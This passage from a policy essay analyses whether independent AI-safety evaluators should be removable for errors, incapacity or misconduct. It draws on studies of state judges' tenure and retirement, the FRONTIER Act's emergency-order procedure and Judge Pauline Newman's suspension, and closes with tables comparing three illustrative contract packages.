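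A reviewer whose only finding so far was wrong is probably still competent, but a randomly chosen replacement is more likely to be. We expect the current reviewer to get 19 percent of future findings wrong and the replacement 13 percent. A company that cared only about accuracy, and lost nothing by replacing reviewers, would therefore switch after that one error.

But new auditors in Lennox's British data reported less accurately because they knew less about the company. If unfamiliarity added more than six percentage points to a new AI evaluator's error rate, switching would make reviews worse. After three errors in five findings, the current reviewer's expected error rate is 33 percent, which is 20 points higher than the replacement's before accounting for unfamiliarity. Unfamiliarity is much less likely to cancel out a gap that large.

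### When judges have to retire

Judges on American state supreme courts are hard to remove, so they are a good group to study for entrenched poor judgement. According to percentages in Ash and MacLeod's *The Performance of Elected Officials* (2016), about 130 of 1,322 such judges died in office, while impeachment ended the careers of only about five. Many states have set a maximum age to deal with the problem of ageing judges.

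In *Mandatory Retirement for Judges Improved Performance on U.S. State Supreme Courts*, Ash and MacLeod (2020) studied 14 states that introduced a retirement age of 70, 72 or 75 between the late 1940s and the early 1990s. They measured a court's performance by how often later judges cited its opinions favourably, and compared the eight years before each reform with the eight years after. To remove national trends, they subtracted the change over the same period in courts without a reform.

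After the reforms, favourable citations rose by about 25 to 30 percent, and the average judge was three to four years younger. Before the reforms, citations in these courts had followed much the same trend as elsewhere, which makes it more likely that the reforms caused the increase. The courts published more opinions, and each opinion seems to have attracted more citations, though that estimate is less precise.

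Replacing older judges with younger ones explains only part of the gain. A judge's citations fall by about 1 percent per year of age, so a court that is four years younger should gain about 4 percent. Ash and MacLeod raise this to 8 percent when they allow for the steeper decline among the oldest judges, but that is still a third of the gain.

The study found some evidence for two other explanations. Chief justices could invite retired judges back part-time, and probably chose the better ones. The productivity of judges who served both before and after the reform also rose, by half to two thirds as much as the whole court's. These judges may have spent less time helping older colleagues, and the court may also have stopped holding everyone to a workload that its slowest member could manage. If something similar happens in a team of AI evaluators, keeping one weak senior member could do more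 harm than that person's own mistakes.

The study is limited for our purposes because citations measure influence, and Ash and MacLeod say they do not observe whether a decision was correct. The reforms had no effect on how often the US Supreme Court overruled the state courts, which is the closest the study comes to measuring error. The states also chose when to introduce a retirement age, so something else may have changed at the same time. Finally, the rule applied to good and bad judges alike, so the study provides evidence about the benefits of turnover but very little about dismissing people for incompetence.

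A retirement age has a great advantage over dismissal because nobody has to decide whether a particular judge has become incapable. It would also be very hard to use as a pretext for removing a judge, since the date is the same however the judge rules. AI reviewers would need a limit based on something other than age, because their problem is outdated expertise. Ash and MacLeod chose to study judges partly because the job changes so little over a career. An AI evaluator's job changes constantly, so turnover might bring larger gains, but only if better-informed replacements were available.

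Other research on ageing judges is less clear. Criminal Legal News' *Study Reveals That Aging Federal Judges May Experience Cognitive Impairment* describes an analysis of hundreds of federal appeals court opinions from 2005 to 2022, which linked age to copying more text from lawyers' briefs. That could be a sign of decline, but an experienced judge may see no point in rewriting a good paragraph. *Aging and Productivity Among Judges* (Bhattacharya and Smyth, 2001) notes that some researchers considered American judges an exception to the usual decline in productivity with age. It studies the High Court of Australia because most judges there write their own judgments, whereas American judges have clerks who can do much of the writing. Evaluators increasingly delegate to AI agents, which could hide a decline in an evaluator's abilities as clerks might hide a judge's.

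### Evidence that protected judges do better

Iaryczower, Lewis and Shum (2013), in *To elect or to appoint?*, estimated that state supreme courts decided 0.1 percent of criminal cases wrongly when voters had no say over the judges, 0.3 percent when voters elected them, and 0.5 percent when judges faced retention votes. This is the opposite of what we might expect if protection from removal kept poor judgement in place.

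Nobody has a list of correct decisions to check these figures against, so Iaryczower and colleagues inferred the errors from a model of how judges vote. Several judges hear the same case, and the law favours one side. Judges who understand the case well tend to agree even when their biases differ, so patterns of agreement indicate how well informed they are. By this measure, judges shielded from voters had 33 percent better information than judges who faced retention votes. The facts of a case also led judges with life appointments to vote against their initial inclination 60 percent of the time, compared with about 36 percent for judges facing voters.

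These figures depend on the model being accurate, and all the estimated error rates are small. States that shield judges from voters also choose them differently, so those states may have had better judges to begin with. Some of the shielded judges still needed politicians to reappoint them, so the comparison covers only removal by voters.

The 2016 study by Ash and MacLeod avoids part of this problem by following the same judges before and after a rule change. Six states switched from contested nonpartisan elections to retention votes, which sitting judges almost never lose. The quality of the judges' work, measured mainly by citations, rose by more than a quarter of a standard deviation. In eight other states that switched from partisan elections to retention votes, quality did not change. Ash and MacLeod describe their effects as often small or barely significant, and the six-state group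 had only 35 judges. But the results suggest that stronger protection improves some reviewers' work and makes no difference to others', depending on who they are and how they got the job.

Protection from removal may improve work partly by freeing up time. *Intrinsic Motivation in Public Service* (Ash and MacLeod, 2015) found that judges did worse work when they were up for election, apparently because campaigning took them away from their cases. An evaluator who has to win a new contract every few months may have a similar problem.

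*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) models when the threat of removal helps. An official chooses between two actions and knows which is better for the public. The public can only guess, and the official may not share its interests. If the public will never learn which action was better, and the official badly wants to stay in office, the official always does what is popular, so the public gets nothing from the official's knowledge. But if the public is likely enough to find out before deciding whether to keep the official, the threat of removal makes even a self-interested official choose the better action.

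The threat of removal could make an AI evaluator more careful about errors that the company can quickly check, such as miscounted refusals. Where nobody can check the finding, it mostly encourages the evaluator to say what the company wants to hear. Maskin and Tirole also argue that officials who can be removed are less likely to make the effort to find out the right answer, so highly technical decisions should go to officials who can't be removed. But the officials in their main model already know the right answer, so the theory explains bad motives better than bad judgement.

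### Single errors, repeated errors and incapacity

The argument for protection is strongest when a company wants to remove a reviewer over a single disputed error. The finding may not have been proven wrong, and even if it was, the reviewer is probably still competent. Replacing the reviewer would improve the reviews slightly at best, and the replacement's unfamiliarity with the company could easily cancel that gain. Allowing removal for such errors would also give the company a pretext it could use against almost any finding. A contract should therefore not include single honest errors among the grounds for removal.

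A single error can be strong evidence of incompetence if competent reviewers hardly ever make it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one reviewer in ten is incompetent, and that the chance of testing the wrong model altogether is one in 20 for an incompetent reviewer and one in 1,000 for a competent one. One such mistake would raise the chance that the reviewer is incompetent from 10 to 85 percent. It would also be hard to argue that the reviewer had taken ordinary care, so a ground for removal such as neglect might already cover the mistake.

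The argument for protection is weaker when a reviewer makes repeated errors. If an independent person has confirmed three unrelated errors in five findings, the reviewer is probably incompetent and will keep getting about a third of findings wrong. Forbidding removal at that point protects the reviewer but harms everyone who relies on the reviews. The Gujarat experiment also gives some reason to think that consequences for inaccuracy make auditors more accurate.

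The record should include only errors that the reviewer has admitted or that someone other than the company has confirmed, and it should count missed dangers as well as false alarms. Otherwise, the company's disagreements with the reviewer will look like a pattern of errors. Even with an honest record, a company could enforce the rule against a reviewer it dislikes and ignore the same record in one it likes. The rule would matter most in long contracts, which give a pattern time to emerge.

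Whether incapacity should be a ground for removal depends on who decides that a reviewer is incapable. An independent doctor can confirm a long illness, so there is little reason to exclude long illness as a ground. Outdated expertise is probably the more common problem in AI, but if the company alone decides whose expertise is outdated, it can use that charge against any reviewer whose methods it dislikes. The evidence from the courts doesn't help with this, because under a retirement age nobody has to decide which judges are incapable.

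An independent panel could decide more fairly if it tested all reviewers of the same kind on the same models, some with planted weaknesses and others known to be sound in the same respect. A reviewer who calls everything dangerous would be wrong about the sound models. The panel's members would need to understand the latest models better than the reviewer does, but the field is small, and many of the people who qualify will be working for an AI company or competing for the reviewer's contract.

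## How can a reviewer's mistakes be corrected without dismissal?

If an AI company dismisses an evaluator over a wrong finding, someone still has to correct the report before the launch, and the evaluator may have been right about everything else. Courts and regulators can correct a decision, or limit the harm it does, without removing the person who made it. If AI reviewers worked under similar arrangements, a contract that forbids removal for error would do less damage.

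### Second opinions

When a trial judge misreads a patent, the losing side can appeal to the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court that hears patent cases. The Federal Circuit can reverse the decision, and the trial judge keeps the job. An AI evaluator's contract could similarly let the company ask a second evaluator to repeat a disputed test.

A second opinion takes time and adds a fee, but its larger drawback depends on who may request it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every evaluator wrongly clears 10 percent of dangerous models and wrongly condemns 10 percent of safe ones, and that their errors are independent. If the company appeals every unfavorable finding and launches whenever the second evaluator clears the model, the share of safe models it has to hold back falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. But the share of dangerous models that get through rises from 10 to 19 percent,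 because each now has two chances to be cleared.

If a second evaluator instead checks every finding, good or bad, and a third decides when the two disagree, both error rates fall to about 3 percent. This requires up to three evaluators with full access to the model, and it works only if they use different methods, since evaluators who run the same faulty test will make the same mistake.

The FRONTIER Act would make reviewers correct some of their own mistakes. Under the U.S. House text, an independent verification organisation (IVO) has seven days to send a supplemental report if new information shows that its earlier clean report no longer holds. The bill has no matching duty to withdraw a false alarm.

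On a panel such as Meta's Oversight Board, one member's mistake rarely decides the result. If members can publish dissents, readers also learn where the majority may have gone wrong. Judge Pauline Newman of the Federal Circuit has written more than 300 dissents since 1984, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court declines to take up suspended 98-year-old judge's bid to hear*. Judges who discipline other judges sometimes dissent publicly too. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) points approvingly to members of a disciplinary council in the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, who dissented publicly over a private order in 2024.

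Five evaluators cost about five times as much as one, and evaluators are already scarce. Publishing dissents also makes it easier to identify and punish individual reviewers. Newman's colleagues later suspended her, and her lawyers accuse them of trying to silence a frequent dissenter.

### Fixed terms, standards and substitutes

A nonrenewable fixed term limits how long a bad reviewer stays and gives the reviewer no reason to please anyone in the hope of reappointment. The US Comptroller General, for example, serves a single 15-year term, while members of the EU's scientific panel on AI serve 24-month terms.

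If reviewers cannot be removed for error, a longer term lets an incompetent one make more mistakes. With the invented error rates used earlier, an incompetent reviewer who makes ten findings a year reaches a third known error after about nine months, if every error comes to light. Under a two-year term, this reviewer has 15 months left and will get about five more findings wrong. Under a five-year term, the figure is about 17. But very short terms force good evaluators to leave just as they begin to understand the company. A reviewer who cannot return may also hope for a job at the company afterwards, so a single term works better with a ban on such jobs for a year or two.

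Competence standards can keep some bad reviewers from starting. EU law requires members of data protection authorities to have the skills for the job. The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to describe its staff's qualifications to get a licence, and to certify in each report that it was qualified to do that assessment. An IVO that knows how to test chatbots but not agents could subcontract the agent tests to a specialist but would remain responsible for the result. Subcontracting deals with outdated expertise much more gently than revoking a licence does.

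A standard for reviewers that is written before any dispute is hard to aim at a particular reviewer. But qualifications are weak evidence of good judgement. If the standard names today's tests, somebody also has to keep updating it, because a poor evaluator might otherwise use it to justify running outdated tests next year.

A temporary substitute can cover an illness. If an evaluator on a $600,000-a-year contract spends five months in hospital, a substitute at the same rate costs an extra $250,000. The company should not choose the substitute on its own, because it could use the illness to bring in someone more lenient.

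Temporary reassignment can last much longer than planned. The Federal Circuit took Judge Newman off new cases for one year in September 2023, and three years later she still wasn't hearing any. An expiry date helps only if an extension requires new evidence, as it does for emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

An evaluator's mistake does less harm if the evaluator cannot stop a launch alone. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO reports an imminent catastrophic risk, but only the Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict the model. Suppose an IVO concludes on 1 March that a new model poses such a risk:

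1. By 4 March, 72 hours later, the IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary.
2. On 5 March, the Secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order on the company. The company normally gets notice first, with a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. The Secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger is too close.
3. By 15 March, the company may apply for a hearing. It can see all the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
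4. By 14 April, the Secretary must decide the application.
5. On 19 April, 45 days after service, the provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it. A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with the facts behind it.
6. A final order issued on 16 April lapses on 15 July, after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts as they then stand.

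A company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Before a final order is issued, courts may review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Filing a suit does not suspend the order, and each day of disobedience can cost the company $10 million.

If the IVO was wrong, the company can lose up to 45 days before the Secretary must either make a full finding or allow the model's release. The Secretary cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts. The delay is serious for a company about to launch, but the bill limits it without affecting the IVO's position. An IVO may also be more willing to raise an alarm if it knows somebody else will check it.

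The hearing is a weaker check than it sounds because the Secretary runs it or picks the officer who does. A company that thinks the order is mistaken must first persuade the person who issued it. Independent review is available only once the order is final, and the company must then show the court that the decision was unreasonable, which is harder than showing it was wrong.

The procedure also corrects false alarms much better than missed dangers. An IVO that overlooks a danger makes no referral. The Secretary can act without one, and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security can order an extra assessment, but both officials would need some other reason to worry about a model that had just received a clean report.

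A correct warning can also fail because the Secretary ignores it. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before making a finding but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the Secretary's orders as the only way a federal actor can restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary does nothing, no other federal official can restrict the model for that reason.

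Congress would receive a copy of every emergency order within three days, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to tell Congress or the IVO about a decision not to act. State attorneys general who opt in would apparently see the referral, though they could not issue an emergency order themselves. It would be harder for the Secretary to quietly ignore a referral if the bill required written reasons for each refusal, sent to the same congressional committees.

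### Judge Newman and the search for a no-fault procedure

Incapacity involves no fault, so it makes sense to handle it separately from misconduct. The United States tries to do this for federal judges under the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act. A chief judge can open a complaint, a special committee of judges investigates, and the judicial council of that court's circuit decides what to do. The council can stop assigning cases to a judge for a limited time, but it cannot remove a judge who has life tenure. A majority of the council can also certify to the President that a judge has a disability and can no longer do the job. The President may then appoint an additional judge, and the disabled judge keeps the office.

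Newman's case began in 2023, when she was in her nineties. Kimberly Moore, the Federal Circuit's chief judge, told her she could retire or take senior status, a form of semi-retirement with fewer cases. CBS News reports that Newman refused both. Moore then opened a complaint, finding probable cause to believe that Newman's health had left her unable to do the work of an active judge and that her delays were holding up cases. A committee of Moore and two other Federal Circuit judges investigated the complaint.

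Court employees described confusion, memory loss, anger and apparent paranoia in Newman, and said she could not remember simple instructions. The committee ordered her to take neuropsychological tests, which measure memory and thinking, with a specialist it chose. It also asked for her medical records and an interview. Newman refused the tests and supplied reports from her own doctors.

The committee then stopped investigating whether Newman was impaired and considered whether her refusal was misconduct. The Judicial Council of the Federal Circuit's *In re Complaint No. 23-90015* (2023) held unanimously that the refusal was "serious misconduct", while also recognising her 39 years of distinguished service. The council barred her from hearing cases for a year. The order, quoted in Fed Circuit Blog's *Federal Circuit Announces Suspension of Judge Newman* (2023), allowed the suspension to be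 renewed if she continued to refuse, and the council renewed it in September 2024 and August 2025.

The third order, the Judicial Council of the Federal Circuit's *In re Complaint No. 23-90015* (2025), makes a strong case for the tests. Aaron Filler, one of Newman's experts, had used a CT perfusion brain scan, but he accepted that it could not rule out every form of cognitive impairment, and the other experts said that doctors don't normally use such scans for this purpose. Another of her experts, Dr Rothstein, testified that he had advised her to take the tests. Newman had also declined to dispute the employees' individual accounts in 2023, dismissing them as "petty grievances". She later blamed her computer trouble on a new sign-on system, but employees had described a decline that began well before the court introduced it.

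The same order shows that the procedure had settled little. Newman argued that if the council believed she was disabled, it should say so on the evidence it had. The council answered that it could not certify a disability to the President without the tests. After she had been suspended for two years, the council had not found her incapable of doing her job.

Newman mainly objected to being judged by people she worked with every day. She wanted the complaint transferred to another circuit. Fix the Court, a group that campaigns for court reform, argued for the same thing in *Complaint Transfer Has Happened More Than 20 Times. It Should Happen Again* (2024). The rules let a council ask the Chief Justice for a transfer in exceptional circumstances. Newman also argued, in her *Reply Brief* (2025) to an appeals court in Washington, that the suspension had long stopped being temporary, that the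 Act threatened judicial independence, and that her colleagues' involvement denied her due process.

The council replied that a transfer might be appropriate once it had to decide whether Newman was disabled. Until then, it said, the only questions were whether the committee had a reasonable basis for ordering the tests and what should follow from her refusal.

No outside tribunal has resolved the dispute. A committee of the Judicial Conference, the courts' national policymaking body, upheld the first suspension in February 2024. Newman sued, but the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Act kept it from hearing certain constitutional challenges to a council's actions. The Supreme Court refused to take the case on 15 June 2026, which left the D.C. Circuit's ruling in place (Davis, 2026, *Justices Turn Down Judge Newman's Suspension Case*).

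Newman got her transfer in August 2026. *Oldest federal judge, 99, gets new shot at proving whether or not* (Perez, 2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts moved the matter to the Eleventh Circuit in Atlanta, in an order that became public on 6 October. *Uncertainty Surrounds Judge Newman's 11th Circ. Transfer* (Kass, 2026) says the transfer offers the neutral evaluation Newman had long asked for, but that lawyers worry about how transparent it will be. Their worry has some basis, because in May the post on The Volokh Conspiracy reported that its author could not find a current list of the Eleventh Circuit council's members online.

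The third suspension was due to end in late August, but Kass (2026), in *Newman's Roadblocks Guide Judicial Conduct Reform Bill*, still called it "ongoing" on 23 September. By then, a Republican House member had introduced a bill to limit judicial suspensions, saying the case had exposed "major flaws" (Law360, *Newman Saga Prompts Bill To Limit Judicial Suspensions*).

### Was the suspension a removal under another name?

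Newman is still legally a judge, but without cases she is in much the same position as an evaluator whose contract continues after the company has cut off access to the model. By October 2026 she was 99 and had gone three years without new cases, so another year's suspension could easily last for the rest of her career.

The council has a good answer to this, which is that Newman could have ended the suspension by taking a noninvasive, one-day test. If a refusal were enough to stop an investigation, any impaired judge could stop one. Litigants also have a strong interest in knowing that the judge deciding their case can follow it.

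But whether it was reasonable to insist on the test depended partly on who was insisting. The chief judge who had opened the complaint also helped to investigate it and choose the examiner, and the council that punished Newman for refusing consisted of her colleagues. Although the council did not have to decide whether she was disabled, it did have to decide how much weight to give accounts from people who worked in the same building, and an outsider could have done that with less suspicion. Councils and chief judges had obtained transfers more than 20 times in other cases, so asking for one in 2023 would have been ordinary. Newman might still have refused the test after a transfer, but she would have lost her best reason for refusing.

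The first suspension therefore seems defensible as a way of getting her to cooperate. The third was effectively a removal, because suspension had twice failed to get her tested and the council still declined to let anyone else take over the case. None of this shows that her colleagues wanted to silence her, and the employees' accounts concern her memory and behaviour, not her opinions. But because the same colleagues kept control of the case for three years, they could not easily prove that her dissents had nothing to do with it.

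An AI reviewer's contract could avoid some of these problems by naming an outside body to order any test, specifying the type of test, and capping the total length of a suspension. Once the suspension reaches that cap, the body would have to decide based on whatever evidence it has, including any refusal to be tested. A wrong decision would matter less than it does for a judge, since ending a contract doesn't require a certificate to the President.

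### Three illustrative packages

The packages below are illustrations, not terms from existing agreements. Each assumes a two-year contract and adds one ground for removal to the package before it. The company, its board committee or a government regulator can start a case, so that someone other than the company can object to a reviewer who keeps missing dangers. "Clear and convincing" evidence is a higher standard than "more likely than not".

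| | Misconduct only | Misconduct and incapacity | Misconduct, incapacity and a pattern of serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An arbitrator whom neither side controls | The arbitrator on misconduct; an independent doctor or technical panel on incapacity | The same people; the technical panel also confirms each error |
| Burden of proof | The accuser must show misconduct by clear and convincing evidence | The same for misconduct; lasting incapacity must be more likely than not | Clear and convincing evidence of three serious errors in two years; an error repeated after a written warning counts again |
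| Reviewer's status meanwhile | Keeps access, except to material the arbitrator thinks it might leak | In an incapacity case, a substitute chosen by the panel takes over for up to six months, and the reviewer stays on full pay | In an error case, keeps working, but a second evaluator checks every new finding |
| Remaining risk | Careless or outdated reviewers stay until the term ends | Careless but capable reviewers stay; the panel may mistake an unusual method for incapacity | Undiscovered errors never count; a company may contest every finding |

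Here is how the packages handle the six test cases, with the two kinds of incapacity separated:

| Case | Misconduct only | Misconduct and incapacity | Misconduct, incapacity and a pattern of serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed finding | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Single error | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Same error in three reviews | Stays, unless ignoring the warning was wilful neglect | The same, unless the panel finds lost competence | Removable if the errors were serious |
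| Five months in hospital | Stays, but nobody does the reviews | Returns after a substitute has filled in | Returns after a substitute has filled in |
| Cannot test agents | Stays | Removable if the panel finds that it can't do the job | Removable if the panel finds that it can't do the job |
| Leak or hidden shareholding | Removable | Removable | Removable |
| Contract runs out | Company can let it lapse | Company can let it lapse | Company can let it lapse |

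All three packages protect a reviewer from dismissal over a disputed finding or a single mistake, and a second assessment can correct the finding. But under all three, the company can still punish the reviewer by not renewing the contract. Making the term non-renewable would prevent this, but the company would lose good reviewers after two years.

The best objection to allowing removal only for misconduct is that a second opinion corrects false alarms but not missed dangers, since a company has no reason to question a clean report. An evaluator who honestly misses one danger after another could therefore go uncorrected for two years. This arrangement suits a reviewer whose findings someone else routinely checks, whether or not the company complains.

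Adding incapacity fixes the hospital case with little downside. The objection is that there is no standard test of whether someone is competent to evaluate AI agents, so the panel would have to invent one, and an evaluator could reasonably object to both the test and the people who wrote it. Newman's case went on for three years even though the experts largely agreed on what the standard test was. The six-month limit would force the panel to decide, perhaps on thin evidence. Testing all reviewers every year would at least avoid singling anyone out.

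Allowing dismissal for repeated serious error would remove the careless evaluator whom the other two packages keep, but it may make the remaining evaluators less useful. Every confirmed error would count towards a dismissal, so the company would have a reason to contest each finding, even when it didn't much care about the result. The evaluator would have a reason to avoid saying anything that a panel could prove wrong. Instead of reporting that "the safeguards failed in 12 of 100 attempts", which someone can check, it might write "we have some concerns about the safeguards", which is nearly impossible to refute and not much help to anyone deciding on a launch. The high burden of proof and the need for three errors would weaken this incentive. The panel could also treat a persistently vague report as a serious error, though it would then have to judge how precise the evaluator could reasonably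 have been.
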